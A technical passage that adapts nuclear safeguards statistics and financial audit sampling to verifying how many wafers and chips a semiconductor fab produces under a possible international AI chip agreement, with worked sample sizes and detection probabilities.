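The IAEA called four a reasonable upper bound and said it corresponds to falsifying items by about 3.5 times the random error. This makes sense if the operator falsifies half the items, because that adds a variance of 3.5²/4, or about three times the ordinary random variance, to the differences, making the total about four times the ordinary variance. Falsifying items by much more would risk detection by the separate checks.

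A factor of four is probably too cautious for a small understatement at a fab. If the average understatement is *d* and each falsified lot is understated by *a*, the extra variance is *d*(*a* − *d*). With a 5% random error, a fab that understates each falsified lot by 3.5 standard deviations, or 17.5%, would have to falsify about 11% of its lots to reach an average of 2%. The random variance then increases by a factor of 2.2 instead of four, and the inspectors need 335 measurements. Their sample would contain about 38 falsified lots, most of which would exceed the three-sigma limit anyway.

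Inspectors don't need an assumed factor once they have the measurements. Franklin's *The Sampling Distribution of the D Statistic* derives the variance of *D* without assuming whether the discrepancies came from diversion, clerical mistakes or measurement error. The variance is the sum of one term for the chance selection of items and another for measurement uncertainty. The paper also shows how to estimate the variance from the declared values, the measured values and the uncertainties of the measurements.

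### Two nuclear plants

The IAEA's manual applies the *D* test to two plants, with very different results. The first is the low-enriched uranium plant whose feed material required 470 pass-fail checks. The second makes mixed-oxide fuel, which contains both plutonium and uranium. In both, the inspectors accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and allow for unequal falsification.

Each plant has several groups of items, so the inspectors calculate *D* for each group and combine the results. They give inputs and opening stocks one sign and outputs and closing stocks the other, as in a material balance. An instrument error common to opening and closing stocks therefore partly cancels. The inspectors take more measurements in the groups that contribute more random error to the total.

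| | Low-enriched uranium plant | Mixed-oxide plant |
|---|---|---|
| Material entering the process | 240,000 kg uranium | 1,536 kg plutonium |
| Goal amount | 1,500 kg (0.6%) | 8 kg (0.5%) |
| Standard deviation of systematic error | 296 kg (0.12%) | 4.9 kg (0.32%) |
| Goal amount ÷ systematic error | 5.1 | 1.6 |
| Measurements in the plan | 40 | 240 |
| Detection probability for the goal amount | 95% | About 47% |

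At the uranium plant, the formula gives 39 measurements, or 40 after rounding within the seven groups. The two largest groups get eight each. Without the allowance for unequal falsification, 17 measurements in total would be enough. The pass-fail plan for the same plant and goal amount requires 994 checks, but this comparison somewhat overstates the *D* test's advantage, because those checks can be crude while the 40 measurements involve weighing and chemical analysis. Neither plan can replace the other, since the pass-fail plan is for gross defects and the *D* test is for bias defects.

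Forty measurements are enough only because the errors are small. The systematic error is 0.12% of the material entering the plant, and the goal amount is about five times as large. A smaller loss would often escape detection. If an operator hid 400 kg through small falsifications, the test would have a 32% chance of detecting it.

At the mixed-oxide plant, the goal amount of 8 kg is a similar share of the material but only 1.6 times the systematic error. A loss would have to be at least 3.29 times that error, or about 16 kg, to be detected with 95% probability. The IAEA found that even very large samples gave a detection probability of only about 50%, and somewhat arbitrarily chose a plan with 240 measurements. By the manual's formula, this plan has a 47% chance of detecting an 8 kg loss, and unlimited measurements would raise that chance only to 49%.

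The manual also gives the probability of detecting a 5 kg loss at this plant under two other plans, with a false-alarm probability of 2.5%. One plan has 427 measurements, and the other has 287 samples for analysis and 653 weighings. The detection probability is 17.2% for both. The IAEA attributed the exact agreement partly to luck, but expected the results to be close because systematic errors dominate.

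Some of what the IAEA counts as systematic error begins as random error. An operator may analyse one sample from a batch and apply the result to every item in it. A random error in that analysis then affects the whole batch, and inspectors cannot average it out by measuring more items from the same batch. The same would happen if a fab tested a few wafers from each lot and used their yield for the whole lot. Inspectors would then do better to spread their measurements over many lots than to re-test many wafers from a few lots.

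## Theory of counting wafers that were never declared

The samples described so far come from the fab's own list of lots or wafers. They can expose a false die count or yield, because inspectors can measure a wafer and compare it with its record. A wafer the fab left off the list can't appear in the sample. If the fab finishes 10,000 wafers and lists 9,800, inspectors could measure all 9,800 and find every record correct.

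Financial auditors have the same problem. An auditor can't find unrecorded sales by checking recorded ones, according to the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a sampling standard from the US board that oversees company auditors. Under the standard, auditors instead sample from a source that would include the missing items, such as shipping documents.

For a fab, that source could be the factory floor. The invented fab has about 20,000 wafers in progress at any time, or 800 lots. If 2% of its production is undeclared, about 16 of those lots have no record. Inspectors who chose lots at random from the floor and looked for them on the list would need to check 137 for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 16.

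The fab could defeat this check by giving each hidden lot the number of a declared one. An inspector who picked either lot would find its number on the list, and would notice the duplicate only if the sample included both. Counting every lot avoids this problem, because the inspector would find 800 lots on the floor and only 784 on the list.

### The wafer balance and its nuclear counterpart

Nuclear accountants calculate "material unaccounted for" (MUF) as opening stock plus inputs, minus outputs and closing stock. The wafer balance has the same form.

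According to the US Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted For*, MUF should be zero at a nuclear site that handles only countable items, and any other value indicates a problem such as an accounting mistake. Some MUF is normal at a site that handles material in bulk, because measurements have errors. In one IAEA example, a plant takes in 400 kg of plutonium, and measurement errors alone give MUF a standard deviation of 2.6 kg. These errors make small discrepancies hard to interpret, and at Tokai in Japan a plutonium shortfall built up over many years. Wafers are countable, so an honest fab's balance should be zero, apart from clerical mistakes and unrecorded breakages.

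But a balance of zero proves nothing if the fab calculated one of the terms from the others. The IAEA gives the example of a plant that calculates its waste as the difference between what enters a process and what leaves it, which always makes MUF zero. If the invented fab calculated scrap this way while declaring 9,800 wafer outs, it would report 400 wafers as scrap, including 200 that were really undeclared output. Inspectors therefore need a separate count of each term.

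### A gap in the balance or a false record

If a fab secretly removes 200 wafers and leaves its other records alone, the balance shows a gap of 200. If it falsifies another record to close the gap, inspectors may find the false record. It can also combine the two by falsifying records to hide only part of the gap.

The IAEA's statistic for this choice is MUF-D, which corrects the operator's balance for the errors that inspectors find in its records. With the sign of *D* reversed for understatement, inspectors add the correction instead of subtracting it:

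corrected balance = declared balance + *D*

Here *D* combines the differences for all the terms, each with the sign that the term has in the balance. The table shows the result for 200 hidden wafers if inspectors check every record without error.

| What the fab does | Declared balance | *D* | Corrected balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the gap | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Overstates scrap by 200 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
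| Understates wafer starts by 200 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Overstates scrap by 40 and closing work in progress by 60 | 100 | 100 | 200 |

In this calculation, wafer outs are the wafers that the fab presents as output. If inspectors see an undeclared lot leave, they have found the understatement directly and don't need the balance. The balance can't detect wafers that are missing from both the starts and the outs unless inspectors have their own count of what entered the fab. The IAEA's manual states this limit: "Material not made available for inspection is clearly not safeguarded."

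Avenhaus (1981), in *Nuclear Material Accountancy and Data verification (The MUF-D-Problem)*, described the usual procedure as two separate tests. Inspectors first compare their measurements with the operator's and then, if they find no significant difference, use the operator's data to test the material balance. An operator can exploit this by hiding part of the loss from each test. A statistic that combines the two tests responds to the whole loss, however the operator divides it.

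The IAEA compared the combined statistic with separate tests at the uranium and mixed-oxide plants described earlier, assuming that the diverter divides the goal amount in the way least likely to be detected. Both approaches also included pass-fail checks. At the uranium plant, the detection probability was 93% with the combined statistic and at most about 90% with separate tests. At the mixed-oxide plant, the probabilities were 41% and at most 23%. The diverter's best strategy against separate tests at the mixed-oxide plant was to put half the loss into the balance and half into small falsifications.

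The combined statistic can also be more precise than either of its parts. In one calculation for the uranium plant, the standard deviation was 212 kg for MUF and 293 kg for *D*, but only 202 kg for MUF-D. The operator's measurement errors affect both MUF and *D*, so subtracting *D* from MUF cancels much of their effect.

A likelihood-ratio test is another alternative. It measures how much better the data fit a dishonest explanation than an honest one. *Use of (D, MUF) and maximum-likelihood methods for detecting falsification and diversion* compared it with a paired test on *D* and MUF and found that it performed better when the operator both diverted material and falsified data.

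These gains matter less for wafers than for plutonium. If inspectors could count every wafer, they would see each gap or false record directly, and the corrected balance would only add up the total. The balance becomes useful when counts contain errors or inspectors check only a sample.

*Notes on the MUF-D statistic (1987)* warned that falsification can make the distribution of MUF-D far from normal, so that detection probabilities based on the honest case are much too high. Suppose the invented fab adds eight nonexistent lots to its closing work in progress, for a total of 812. If inspectors look for 40 of the listed lots, there is a 67% chance that all 40 exist and *D* is zero. If one is missing, scaling up the sample gives a *D* of about 508 wafers, although the true figure is 200. The inspectors would have to look for 254 lots to have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

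If a fab repeats the falsification every month, inspectors can test a series of balances. *International safeguards for a MOX facility* found that many methods for a series of MUF values can be adapted to MUF-D, and applied them to falsification spread over a long period. The monthly balances are also linked, because one month's closing work in progress is the next month's opening figure. *Verification of the near real time accountancy data* accounted for such links in deriving the best test for a series of periods.

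### Scrap, monitor wafers and reclaimed wafers

Wafers falsely reported as scrapped are easy to detect if the fab has to keep its scrap. If 200 of the 400 wafers on the scrap list are missing, an inspector who asks to see five chosen at random has a 97% chance of picking at least one of the missing ones. If the fab has already crushed the scrap or sent it away, the inspector can check only the paperwork. An agreement could require fabs to store scrapped wafers until inspectors have taken a sample.

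The fab might then put other wafers in the scrap store, such as used monitor wafers. Fabs use these to check that their tools work properly, and they never become chips. If inspectors only counted the wafers in the store, a monitor wafer could pass for a missing product wafer. Inspectors would need to check that each scrapped wafer carried the expected circuit pattern before anyone reclaimed it, because reclaiming strips off the layers and polishes the surface so that the silicon can be used again.

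A fab could also hide production at the start of the line by registering 200 product wafers as monitor wafers, which would lower its declared wafer starts and keep its wafer accounts balanced. If it used 3,000 monitors a month (an assumed number), the extra 200 would raise that total by less than 7%, whereas reporting them as scrap would double the scrap count. An inspector who compares wafer starts with purchases of new silicon could miss reclaimed wafers, which can enter production without a new purchase.

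The balance would therefore have to cover every wafer in the building, including monitor wafers and any wafers sent out for reclaiming and returned. Inspectors could compare the fab's figures with those of its silicon suppliers and reclaiming contractors. The IAEA similarly compares shippers' and receivers' figures for nuclear material, and its manual recommends such checks to detect diversions that a plant's own balance cannot reveal. These checks are less useful if the same government controls both the fab and the company whose figures are being compared with it.

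### Counting at a checkpoint

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that six include tracking of chip production and three include fab inspections. They consider supply-chain controls sufficient to keep new chips within an agreement if every relevant chip is tracked from fabrication onwards. Chips from a wafer missing from the records would never be tracked. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would halt production of AI chips at any facility where tracking was not feasible, so a fab that could not provide a reliable count might have to stop making them.

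The simplest count is at a point that every finished wafer must pass. Suppose that the invented fab hides 200 of its 10,000 wafers in eight lots, and that these lots pass the checkpoint in eight different hours of a 720-hour month. Inspectors who watch during randomly chosen hours will see any undeclared lot that passes while they are there. The pass-fail formula gives the number of hours they need for a 95% chance of seeing at least one:

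720 × (1 − 0.05^(1/8)) = 224.9

or about 225 hours, nearly a third of the month.

Even that depends on the fab spreading out the hidden lots. If it moves all eight through in the same hour, the inspectors need to watch for 684 hours to have a 95% chance of being there. The fab must also be unable to see when the inspectors are watching, or it could wait for them to leave.

According to the IAEA's glossary, the chance of detecting an event depends on how often inspectors look and how long the evidence lasts, so longer-lasting evidence is easier to detect. If every outgoing lot had to spend 24 hours in a storage area, and the eight hidden lots were there on different days, one visit on each of nine randomly chosen days would give a detection probability of about 97%. But the fab could again lower that probability by putting all eight lots there on the same day.

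With continuous counting, inspectors don't need to guess when the lots will pass. A sealed counter or camera at the exit could record every wafer, and inspectors would compare the total with the declared wafer outs. Even if the device missed 0.1% of wafers (an assumption), it would count 9,990 of the invented fab's 10,000, which is 190 more than the fab declared.

Interruptions in counting are more dangerous than small counting errors. A counter that works 99.9% of the time is off for 43 minutes a month, which might be long enough to move eight lots. The exit would have to stay closed whenever the counter failed, and inspectors would need seals or cameras on every other exit. Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF* explains that nuclear safeguards combine such measures with accounting because neither is a complete check by itself.

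### Inferring output from meters

If inspectors can't count the wafers directly, they could estimate output from something that the fab consumes or records while making them, such as electricity. The estimate would vary from month to month even at an honest fab. Assume that this scatter is 3% and that each month's error is independent. With 5% false alarms and 95% detection, the number of months needed to detect a 2% understatement is

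(3.29 × 3% / 2%)² = 24.4

or 25 months in practice. By then the invented fab would have hidden 150,000 good dies.

This calculation assumes that inspectors know exactly how much electricity a wafer requires. If they learned it from 36 months of verified production with the same scatter, their calibration would have an error of 3%/√36, or 0.5%. That error is systematic, and it raises the time needed from 25 months to 76. If the fab supplied the calibration while already understating output by 2%, the electricity per declared wafer would look normal, and the test would never detect the understatement.

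The 3% is not a measured value. Published energy studies are more useful for showing why electricity per wafer changes. EPRI, a US electricity research institute, compared 14 fabs by the energy they used per square inch of wafer processed. *Fab Energy Analysis* found that this kind of measure was related to wafer size, circuit feature size, and the area and age of the fab, with feature size explaining the most. Chen likewise notes in *Energy Efficiency Standards Initiative* that power use per wafer area varies with the technology and process complexity. A fab that switched some production to a more complex chip could use more electricity without making more wafers.

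Efficiency improvements have the opposite effect and could hide an understatement. Semiconductor Digest (2012) reported an industry survey in which process equipment used more than half of a fab's energy, and the equipment's energy use per unit of production halved between 1997 and 2011. If steady, that decline is nearly 5% a year, enough to offset a 2% understatement in about five months. This is an average across fabs, some of them new, and a single fab might improve more slowly. An operator could also save energy deliberately. The consultancy McKinsey estimated that fabs could cut their energy costs by 20% to 30%, with half of the savings coming from changes in plant management.

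Much of a fab's electricity use may also depend little on output, because its clean rooms keep running when it makes fewer wafers. If only half of its consumption varied with production, making 2% more wafers would raise the total by 1%. A 1.5% scatter in the electricity reading would then produce the assumed 3% scatter in estimated output.

Material use is more closely tied to individual wafers. A fab spreads photoresist, a light-sensitive liquid, on a wafer before printing each patterned layer. Inspectors could estimate the number of wafers by dividing the photoresist used by the normal amount per wafer, but a fab could hide extra wafers by using 2% less on each wafer or blaming the extra consumption on waste. Combining four indirect measures, each with 3% scatter, would cut the wait from 25 months to seven if their errors were independent. A change in product mix could shift all four together,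 though, and averaging would not remove that error.

Tool records could be much more precise, because lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns, process wafers one at a time and can log each one. If every wafer passes through these machines 60 times (an assumed number), the invented fab's 200 hidden wafers add 12,000 passes a month to the 588,000 that its declared output requires. The fab could delete the extra entries if it controlled the logs. It could also attribute the extra passes to monitor wafers or to rework, which means stripping off a badly printed layer and printing it again.

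A counter controlled by the inspectors would be harder to falsify. It could identify each wafer at one layer that every product wafer needs, so that a wafer passing through twice would be counted only once. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only ASML makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. For chips made with these machines, ASML might be able to install the counters, so an agreement could ask it to do so instead of relying on each fab.

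## Simulation studies comparing the tests

The sample sizes calculated so far assume that inspectors know how large the measurement errors are. In practice, inspectors have to estimate these errors from earlier inspections, and a poor estimate leads to the wrong sample size and alarm threshold. They must also choose their tests without knowing whether a fab has spread its falsification thinly or concentrated it in a few lots. Researchers have studied these problems with model nuclear plants and real company accounts, but nobody appears to have published a similar study of a fab.

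### Estimating the measurement errors

Inspectors can separate their own errors from the operator's without measuring any item twice. Each item has one value from the operator and one from the inspectors. Both depend on the item's true value, but their errors are independent, so the covariance of the values (how far they rise and fall together) estimates how much the true values vary. Subtracting it from the variance of the inspectors' values leaves the variance of the inspectors' errors. This is called Grubbs' estimator. Comparing the averages from different inspection periods then separates systematic from random error.

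The subtraction is unreliable when real variation between items is large compared with the errors. In a simulation by Burr and colleagues, the traditional estimator performed poorly unless the items were almost identical. They got better results from the relative difference within each pair, which gives only the two parties' combined error. *D* requires only this combined error, so this version would suit a fab whose yields vary from lot to lot.

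Burr and colleagues simulated a plant with 200 items of about one unit each, a combined random error of 5.1% and a combined systematic error of 0.51%. The inspectors want to detect a loss of eight units, or 4% of the total, with 95% probability and 5% false alarms. If they knew the errors exactly, they would take 22 measurements. Burr and colleagues simulated estimating the errors at least 100,000 times to see how much the calculated sample size would differ from 22.

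With only four earlier pairs, two from each of two periods, the root-mean-square error in the sample size was 12.9 measurements. Larger sets of earlier data, such as ten pairs from each of five periods, reduced it to between 6.3 and 8.0. Inspectors who took ten measurements instead of 22 because of such an error would have a 76% chance of detecting the loss instead of 95%. If they also underestimated the standard deviation of *D* by a quarter, their false-alarm probability would be 11% instead of 5%.

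The lowest figure, 6.3, came from 500 earlier pairs and is still a large error for a sample of 22. By the variance formula, 500 pairs give a good estimate of the random error, but if they come from only five periods, the inspectors have five averages to estimate the systematic error from. Data from more periods would help them more than additional pairs from the same five.

A 2% understatement makes the problem much worse, because it is closer to the smallest understatement that the test can reliably detect. With the same errors, the inspectors need 238 measurements. If they wrongly estimate the systematic error as 0.4%, they will plan only 125, and if they estimate it as 0.6%, about 2,700. An inspectorate would therefore need data from many calibration periods before it could say with much confidence that a fab was not understating its output by 2%.

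### Spread and concentrated falsification

Burr and colleagues also compared *D* with separate checks on each item, but their published figures need correcting. In their example, items hold 15 units on average, the operator falsifies ten of the 200 items by eight units each, and the inspectors measure 30 items. They report a detection probability of 0.65 for *D* and 0.27 for the separate checks, yet conclude that *D* does worse.

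The two figures appear to be transposed. The paper's variance formula gives *D* a standard deviation of about 226 units. The operator has hidden only 80 units, so the probability that *D* exceeds the paper's alarm threshold is about 0.26. A similar calculation gives about 0.64 for the separate checks, so the conclusion is still right for this example.

Even the corrected comparison overstates *D*'s relative performance, because an honest operator would exceed its threshold of one standard deviation 16% of the time, whereas the separate checks have a false-alarm probability of about 4%. With its threshold set for 5% false alarms, *D* would detect this falsification only about 10% of the time.

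For 20, 30 and 40 falsified items, the paper also reports detection probabilities of 0.17, 0.08 and 0.06 for the separate checks and 0.17, 0.15 and 0.14 for *D*. Burr and colleagues present these as cases in which *D* can do better, but *D* has almost no power here, since it detects fraud 14% to 17% of the time with a 16% false-alarm probability. It is also unclear what the operator does in these cases. If he falsified 40 items by eight units each, *D* should detect it about 65% of the time rather than 14%.

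Suppose again that the invented fab hides 6,000 good dies, or 2% of its monthly output, and that inspectors re-test 68 of its 400 lots with a random error of 5% and no systematic error. The table shows how the detection probability depends on the number of lots the fab falsifies.

| Lots falsified | Understatement of each | Separate checks | *D* | Both tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 2% | 27% | 95% | At least 91% |
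| 160 | 5% | 49% | 93% | At least 89% |
| 80 | 10% | 90% | 91% | At least 86% |
| 24 | 33% | 99% | 83% | At least 99% |
| 8 | 100% | 80% | 71% | At least 78% |

The false-alarm probability is 9% for the separate checks and 5% for *D*. If inspectors ran both, an honest fab could face a false alarm up to 14% of the time. The last column therefore uses stricter limits for each test to keep the total at or below 5%. This lowers the probability of detection by a few percentage points for the falsifications that *D* detects best, but a fab can no longer avoid detection by spreading the falsification or concentrating it in 24 lots. Its best remaining choice in the table is to declare no output from eight lots, which the pass-fail plan with 125 lots detects.

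A plan based on *D* alone can be weaker still when measurements are precise, because it then requires so few of them. If the random error were 3%, 25 lots would be enough to detect a uniform 2% understatement with 95% probability. But if a fab understated 24 lots by a third, there would be a 20% chance that the sample included none of them. The IAEA therefore uses the larger of its two sample sizes, which here is the 47 lots needed for medium-sized defects. With a random error of 5%, it would be the 68 lots needed for *D*.

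The accuracy of the cruder instrument also affects which sample size is larger. If a quick check with it could reliably find any lot understated by more than 10%, the fab would have to falsify at least 80 lots, and the sample needed to find one of them would fall from 47 lots to 15. *D* would then determine how many lots the inspectors re-test with the more accurate instrument.

The IAEA considered a more general approach in which the diverter chooses how many items to falsify and by how much to falsify each one, and the inspectors choose their best response. Its limited calculations led to basically the same plans. Falkowski and colleagues (1991) also treated data verification as a game, and proved that the *D* test is optimal when the inspector checks every item or only one. Real samples lie between these extremes, so the proof doesn't show which test a fab inspectorate should use.

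Krieger and Avenhaus (2019), in *Optimal Tests for Verification Sampling Plans*, used analysis and simulation to compare separate checks alone, *D* alone and the two together. Krieger, Bevill and colleagues (2023), in *The effectiveness of sampling plans based on both item-by-item tests and the stratum D-statistic*, note that the IAEA's current sampling plans assume separate checks, although *D* is better at detecting bias defects. They investigated whether adding *D* would let inspectors reach the required detection probability with smaller samples. In the fab example, adding *D* would clearly allow smaller samples for a uniform understatement, since separate checks alone would need 641 lots.

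### Combining two estimates of a loss

The same issue arises when an operator splits a loss between the material balance and false records. *The Use of (D,MUF) and Maximum-Likelihood Methods for Detecting Falsification and Diversion* (Goldman and Beedgen, 1982) calculates how well the likelihood-ratio test would detect such a split, compared with separate limits for *D* and the balance.

In one example, the operator's data show a loss of 1 kg and the inspectors' data show a loss of 3 kg, each with a standard deviation of 1 kg. The test with separate limits raises no alarm, but the likelihood-ratio test does.

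The next table gives detection probabilities for a loss of twice the standard deviation of the operator's balance, with 5% false alarms.

| Share of loss hidden by false records | Equal errors: separate limits | Equal errors: likelihood ratio | Inspectors' error four times larger: separate limits | Inspectors' error four times larger: likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 78% | 38% | 48% |
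| Half | 22% | 61% | 14% | 19% |
| All | 34% | 53% | 11% | 9% |

When the inspectors measure as accurately as the operator, the choice of test matters a great deal, especially if the operator splits the loss. When the inspectors' errors are four times larger than the operator's, neither test detects false records well, and the likelihood-ratio test does slightly worse than the other if the operator hides the whole loss. Goldman and Beedgen concluded that inspectors should still consider the likelihood-ratio test. But a fab inspectorate with a poor tester would probably gain more by buying a better one than by changing its statistical test.

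### A fuel plant in three sizes

Reardon, Mullen and Harms (1981), in *Calculation of Parameters for Inspection Planning and Evaluation*, calculated detection probabilities for a model low-enriched uranium fuel plant with an annual throughput of 200, 400 or 600 tons. In each case, the goal was to detect the loss of 2,500 kg of uranium, which is 1.25% of the smallest throughput and 0.42% of the largest. The inspectors could measure the product as finished fuel assemblies, as fuel rods or as pellets not yet loaded into rods.

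| Product measured | Inspectors' random and systematic errors (each) | 200 tons | 400 tons | 600 tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assemblies | 1% | 31.8% | 9.3% | 6.4% |
| Rods | 0.5% | 67.2% | 19.4% | 11.3% |
| Pellets | 0.1% | 90.5% | 50.1% | 26.5% |

These figures are for plants with an inventory of about a third of annual throughput and a diverter who chooses his best strategy. The false-alarm probability is 5% a year, so measuring assemblies at the largest plant is barely better than raising alarms at random. Reducing the pellet errors again, to 0.05%, raises the detection probability there only to 28.1%. By then most of the uncertainty comes from other materials, such as scrap and the cylinders of uranium feed.

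Plant size would have the same effect under an agreement whose detection goal was a fixed number of chips. Six thousand hidden dies are 2% of the hypothetical fab's monthly output, but 0.5% of the output of a fab four times as large. Inspectors would need much smaller systematic errors at the larger fab to detect the same number of hidden dies.

Taking more measurements often helped less than making them more accurate. When Reardon and colleagues cut the number of accurate measurements at a 600-ton plant from 144 to 49, the detection probability fell only from 28.5% to 25.1%. But a similar cut at a 200-ton plant with a large inventory, from 93 to 43, reduced it from 89.0% to 61.9%, because the loss to be detected was large enough relative to the systematic error for random error to matter.

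Mullen and Reardon (1981), in *Analysis of the Impact of Safeguards Criteria*, varied seven features of a similar plant and its inspection. The quality of the inspectors' measurements, the goal amount and the plant's throughput affected the detection probability most. At a chip fab, an inspectorate could control only the quality of its measurements, because the agreement would set the goal amount and the owner would decide the fab's size.

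Reardon and colleagues also considered a small, consistent falsification that closely resembles a fab's understatement of yield. The operator of the 200-ton plant removes 75 kg of uranium-235 over a year and replaces it with natural uranium, which lowers the fuel's enrichment from the declared 3.00% to 2.96%. If the standard deviation is 0.02 percentage points, a single pellet sample has a 64% chance of exposing the difference at a 5% false-alarm rate. Three samples would raise this chance to about 97% if their errors were independent.

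Getting access to the right pellets was therefore a bigger obstacle than the statistics. Reardon and colleagues assumed that the plant would have about a week's notice of an inspection, long enough to put pellets with the declared enrichment at the loading station. They suggested taking pellets from rods already in storage, which the plant would have filled before it knew that inspectors were coming. Similarly, inspectors at a fab could sample finished wafers already in storage instead of the lots that come off the line during their visit.

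### Rare errors in company accounts

Financial auditors use a version of *D* called the difference estimator, which compares the recorded and correct values of a sample of accounts. The correct value usually matches the record exactly, so most of the differences are zero. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, a report from the US National Academies, cites a study of audits by a large accounting firm. The study found a median error rate of 2.4% for accounts receivable and 15.4% for inventory, but it used audits with many errors, so typical rates may be lower.

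In *Behavior of major statistical estimators in sampling accounting populations* (American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, 1975), Neter and Loebbecke tested the difference estimator on four sets of real accounts. They created versions of each set with different error rates and drew 600 random samples of 100 items from each version. They then counted how often the usual 95.4% confidence interval contained the true total error.

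When 0.5% of the items had errors, the interval contained the true value only 21% to 31% of the time. This rose to 30% to 42% at an error rate of 1%, and to 62% to 97% at 10%. At the 0.5% rate, about 61% of samples of 100 contain no errors. The estimated error and its estimated standard deviation are then both zero, which makes the auditor seem certain that the accounts are correct.

Neter and Loebbecke also estimated the total from the correct values alone, without pairing them with the records. The resulting confidence interval contained the true value 82% to 94% of the time at the lowest error rate, but the standard error was 18% to 36% of the total, compared with about 1% or less for the difference estimator. Pairing was still worthwhile, but the auditors could not rely on the normal distribution to judge the result's accuracy. *The Bootstrap* (2023), a guide for government auditors,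 describes the same kind of sample, with many zeros and only a few errors.

The difference estimator can understate its uncertainty when nearly every sampled record shows a difference of zero. This should not affect a test for a uniform understatement of yield, because every lot would contain the understatement and also show some measurement error. It would affect exact counts of wafers or dies, since nearly every honest record of these has a difference of zero. If 100 wafers all match their records, the difference estimator gives zero with no apparent uncertainty, but under the pass-fail formula up to 3% of the records could still be false at 95% confidence.

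In the late 1950s and early 1960s, Kenneth Stringer of the accounting firm Deloitte, Haskins & Sells worked with Frederick Stephan of Princeton University to develop an auditing method for this situation. It gives an upper limit for the total error even when the sample contains no errors. In the modern version, auditors select individual dollars instead of accounts, so an account recorded at $1,000 is ten times as likely to enter the sample as one recorded at $100.

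A fab inspectorate could not use this method unchanged, because the method assumes that records are overstated and that no error exceeds the recorded amount. If inspectors selected lots in proportion to declared output, a lot with only two-thirds of its true output recorded would be two-thirds as likely to be selected as the same lot recorded in full, and a lot with a declared output of zero would never be selected. Selecting lots in proportion to their candidate dies would avoid this, provided that inspectors had verified the die count and the number of wafers in each lot. The number of candidate dies would also limit how much a lot's output could be understated.

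## Measurement records from nuclear plants

The sample sizes given so far depend on error rates taken from simulations, planning examples or assumptions. For nuclear plants, the IAEA can check such error rates against more than 30 years of real measurements. Its database pairs each measurement by an inspector with the operator's declared value for the same item.

### What the instruments achieve

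The IAEA uses these pairs to set target values for measurement errors. A target value is the random or systematic error that a typical plant laboratory, or an inspector in the field, should achieve in a single measurement under normal working conditions. Target values are goals with no legal force. European specialists drew up the first list in 1979, and the IAEA published an international one in 1993. The latest full edition is the IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022). Krzysztoszek, Berlizov and colleagues (2024), in *International Target Values*, explain that the IAEA now reviews the values continuously instead of revising them every ten years, so some may have changed since that edition.

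To compile the values, IAEA analysts check the paired data, remove outliers and divide the remaining differences into random and systematic parts. Specialists from laboratories, plants and national authorities then review the results and agree on final figures. If an instrument has too few paired measurements, the specialists supply a "prospective" value from their technical knowledge and replace it once enough data exist. An agreement on chips would probably have to start with prospective values for everything, because it would have no paired records from fabs.

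For each of five target values, the table gives the smallest discrepancy that inspectors could detect with 95% probability and a 5% false-alarm rate. This is 3.29 times the systematic error, assuming the operator's value is exact.

| Measurement | Random error | Systematic error | Smallest reliably detectable discrepancy | Measurements needed to detect 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighing up to 20 kg on an electronic balance | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.07% | 1 |
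| Chemical analysis of a pure uranium compound by titration | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.33% | 1 |
| Neutron counting of a can of plutonium oxide | 1% | 0.5% | 1.6% | 9 |
| Neutron counting of a low-enriched uranium fuel assembly | 4% | 2% | 6.6% | Impossible |
| Neutron counting of plutonium in a waste drum | 10% | 5% | 16% | Impossible |

A neutron counter measures an item from outside its container, so the item stays intact, but everything else in the container affects the result. The systematic error for a waste drum is 250 times the error for a balance. Inspectors could therefore easily detect a 2% discrepancy in some parts of a plant but never in others.

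The limits are higher in practice because the operator's measurements also have errors, and because most quantities require more than one measurement. For example, measuring how much uranium is in a drum of powder requires weighing the drum, with a systematic error of 0.05%, and analysing a sample, with a systematic error of 0.1%. If the operator and the inspectors each do both, the combined systematic error is 0.16% and the smallest reliably detectable discrepancy is 0.52%. Taking the sample also adds a random error of 0.2%. The IAEA has not yet defined a systematic error for sampling powder, or for sampling most other materials on its list.

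### Separating the errors in paired records

The IAEA separates random from systematic error by comparing the differences within each inspection period with the differences between periods. Suppose that inspectors re-test ten lots a month at the invented fab, and that the gaps between measured and declared yield vary within each month with a standard deviation of 3%. Random error alone would make the monthly averages vary by 3%/√10, or 0.95%. If they actually vary by 1.2%, something that changes from month to month must account for the rest:

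√(1.2² − 0.95²) = 0.73%

This is the short-term systematic error.

If the fab now understates every lot by 2%, all the gaps grow by about the same amount. The variation within and between months hardly changes, so the two error estimates stay the same. The understatement appears only in the overall average, where it looks the same as an error in the reference wafers.

The method assumes that the operator is not falsifying its data, as Burr, Bonner and colleagues note in *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*. A fab could exploit this by varying the size of its understatement. If it alternated between 1% and 3%, it would still hide 2% on average, but the estimated systematic error would eventually rise from 0.73% to 1.24%. Inspectors would then believe that the smallest understatement they could reliably detect in a month was 4.1% instead of 2.4%, and would set their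 alarm threshold too high. The IAEA's target values give some protection against this because they draw on records from plants around the world, so one operator has little influence on them.

Paired records can also reveal errors that calculations from first principles miss. Burr and colleagues discuss an instrument that estimates uranium enrichment from the gamma rays coming through a container's wall. Calculations from the known sources of error put its random error between less than 0.5% and about 1%. Paired data for the uranium-235 in drums of uranium oxide gave 2% to 4%, and the total error for some other items was between 4% and 20%. *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards* (Bonner, Burr and colleagues, 2017) calls this excess "dark uncertainty" and attributes it to changing conditions inside plants and to items that differ from those used for calibration.

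An inspection plan becomes unreliable if the random measurement error is much larger than the inspectors assumed. If there is no systematic error, they need three measurements to detect a 2% discrepancy when the random error is 1%, but 44 when it is 4%. If they planned for 1% when the error was actually 4%, and so took only three measurements and set their threshold too low, they would accuse an honest operator 34% of the time. A fab inspectorate would run the same risk if it took its error rates from test equipment specifications instead of from paired measurements.

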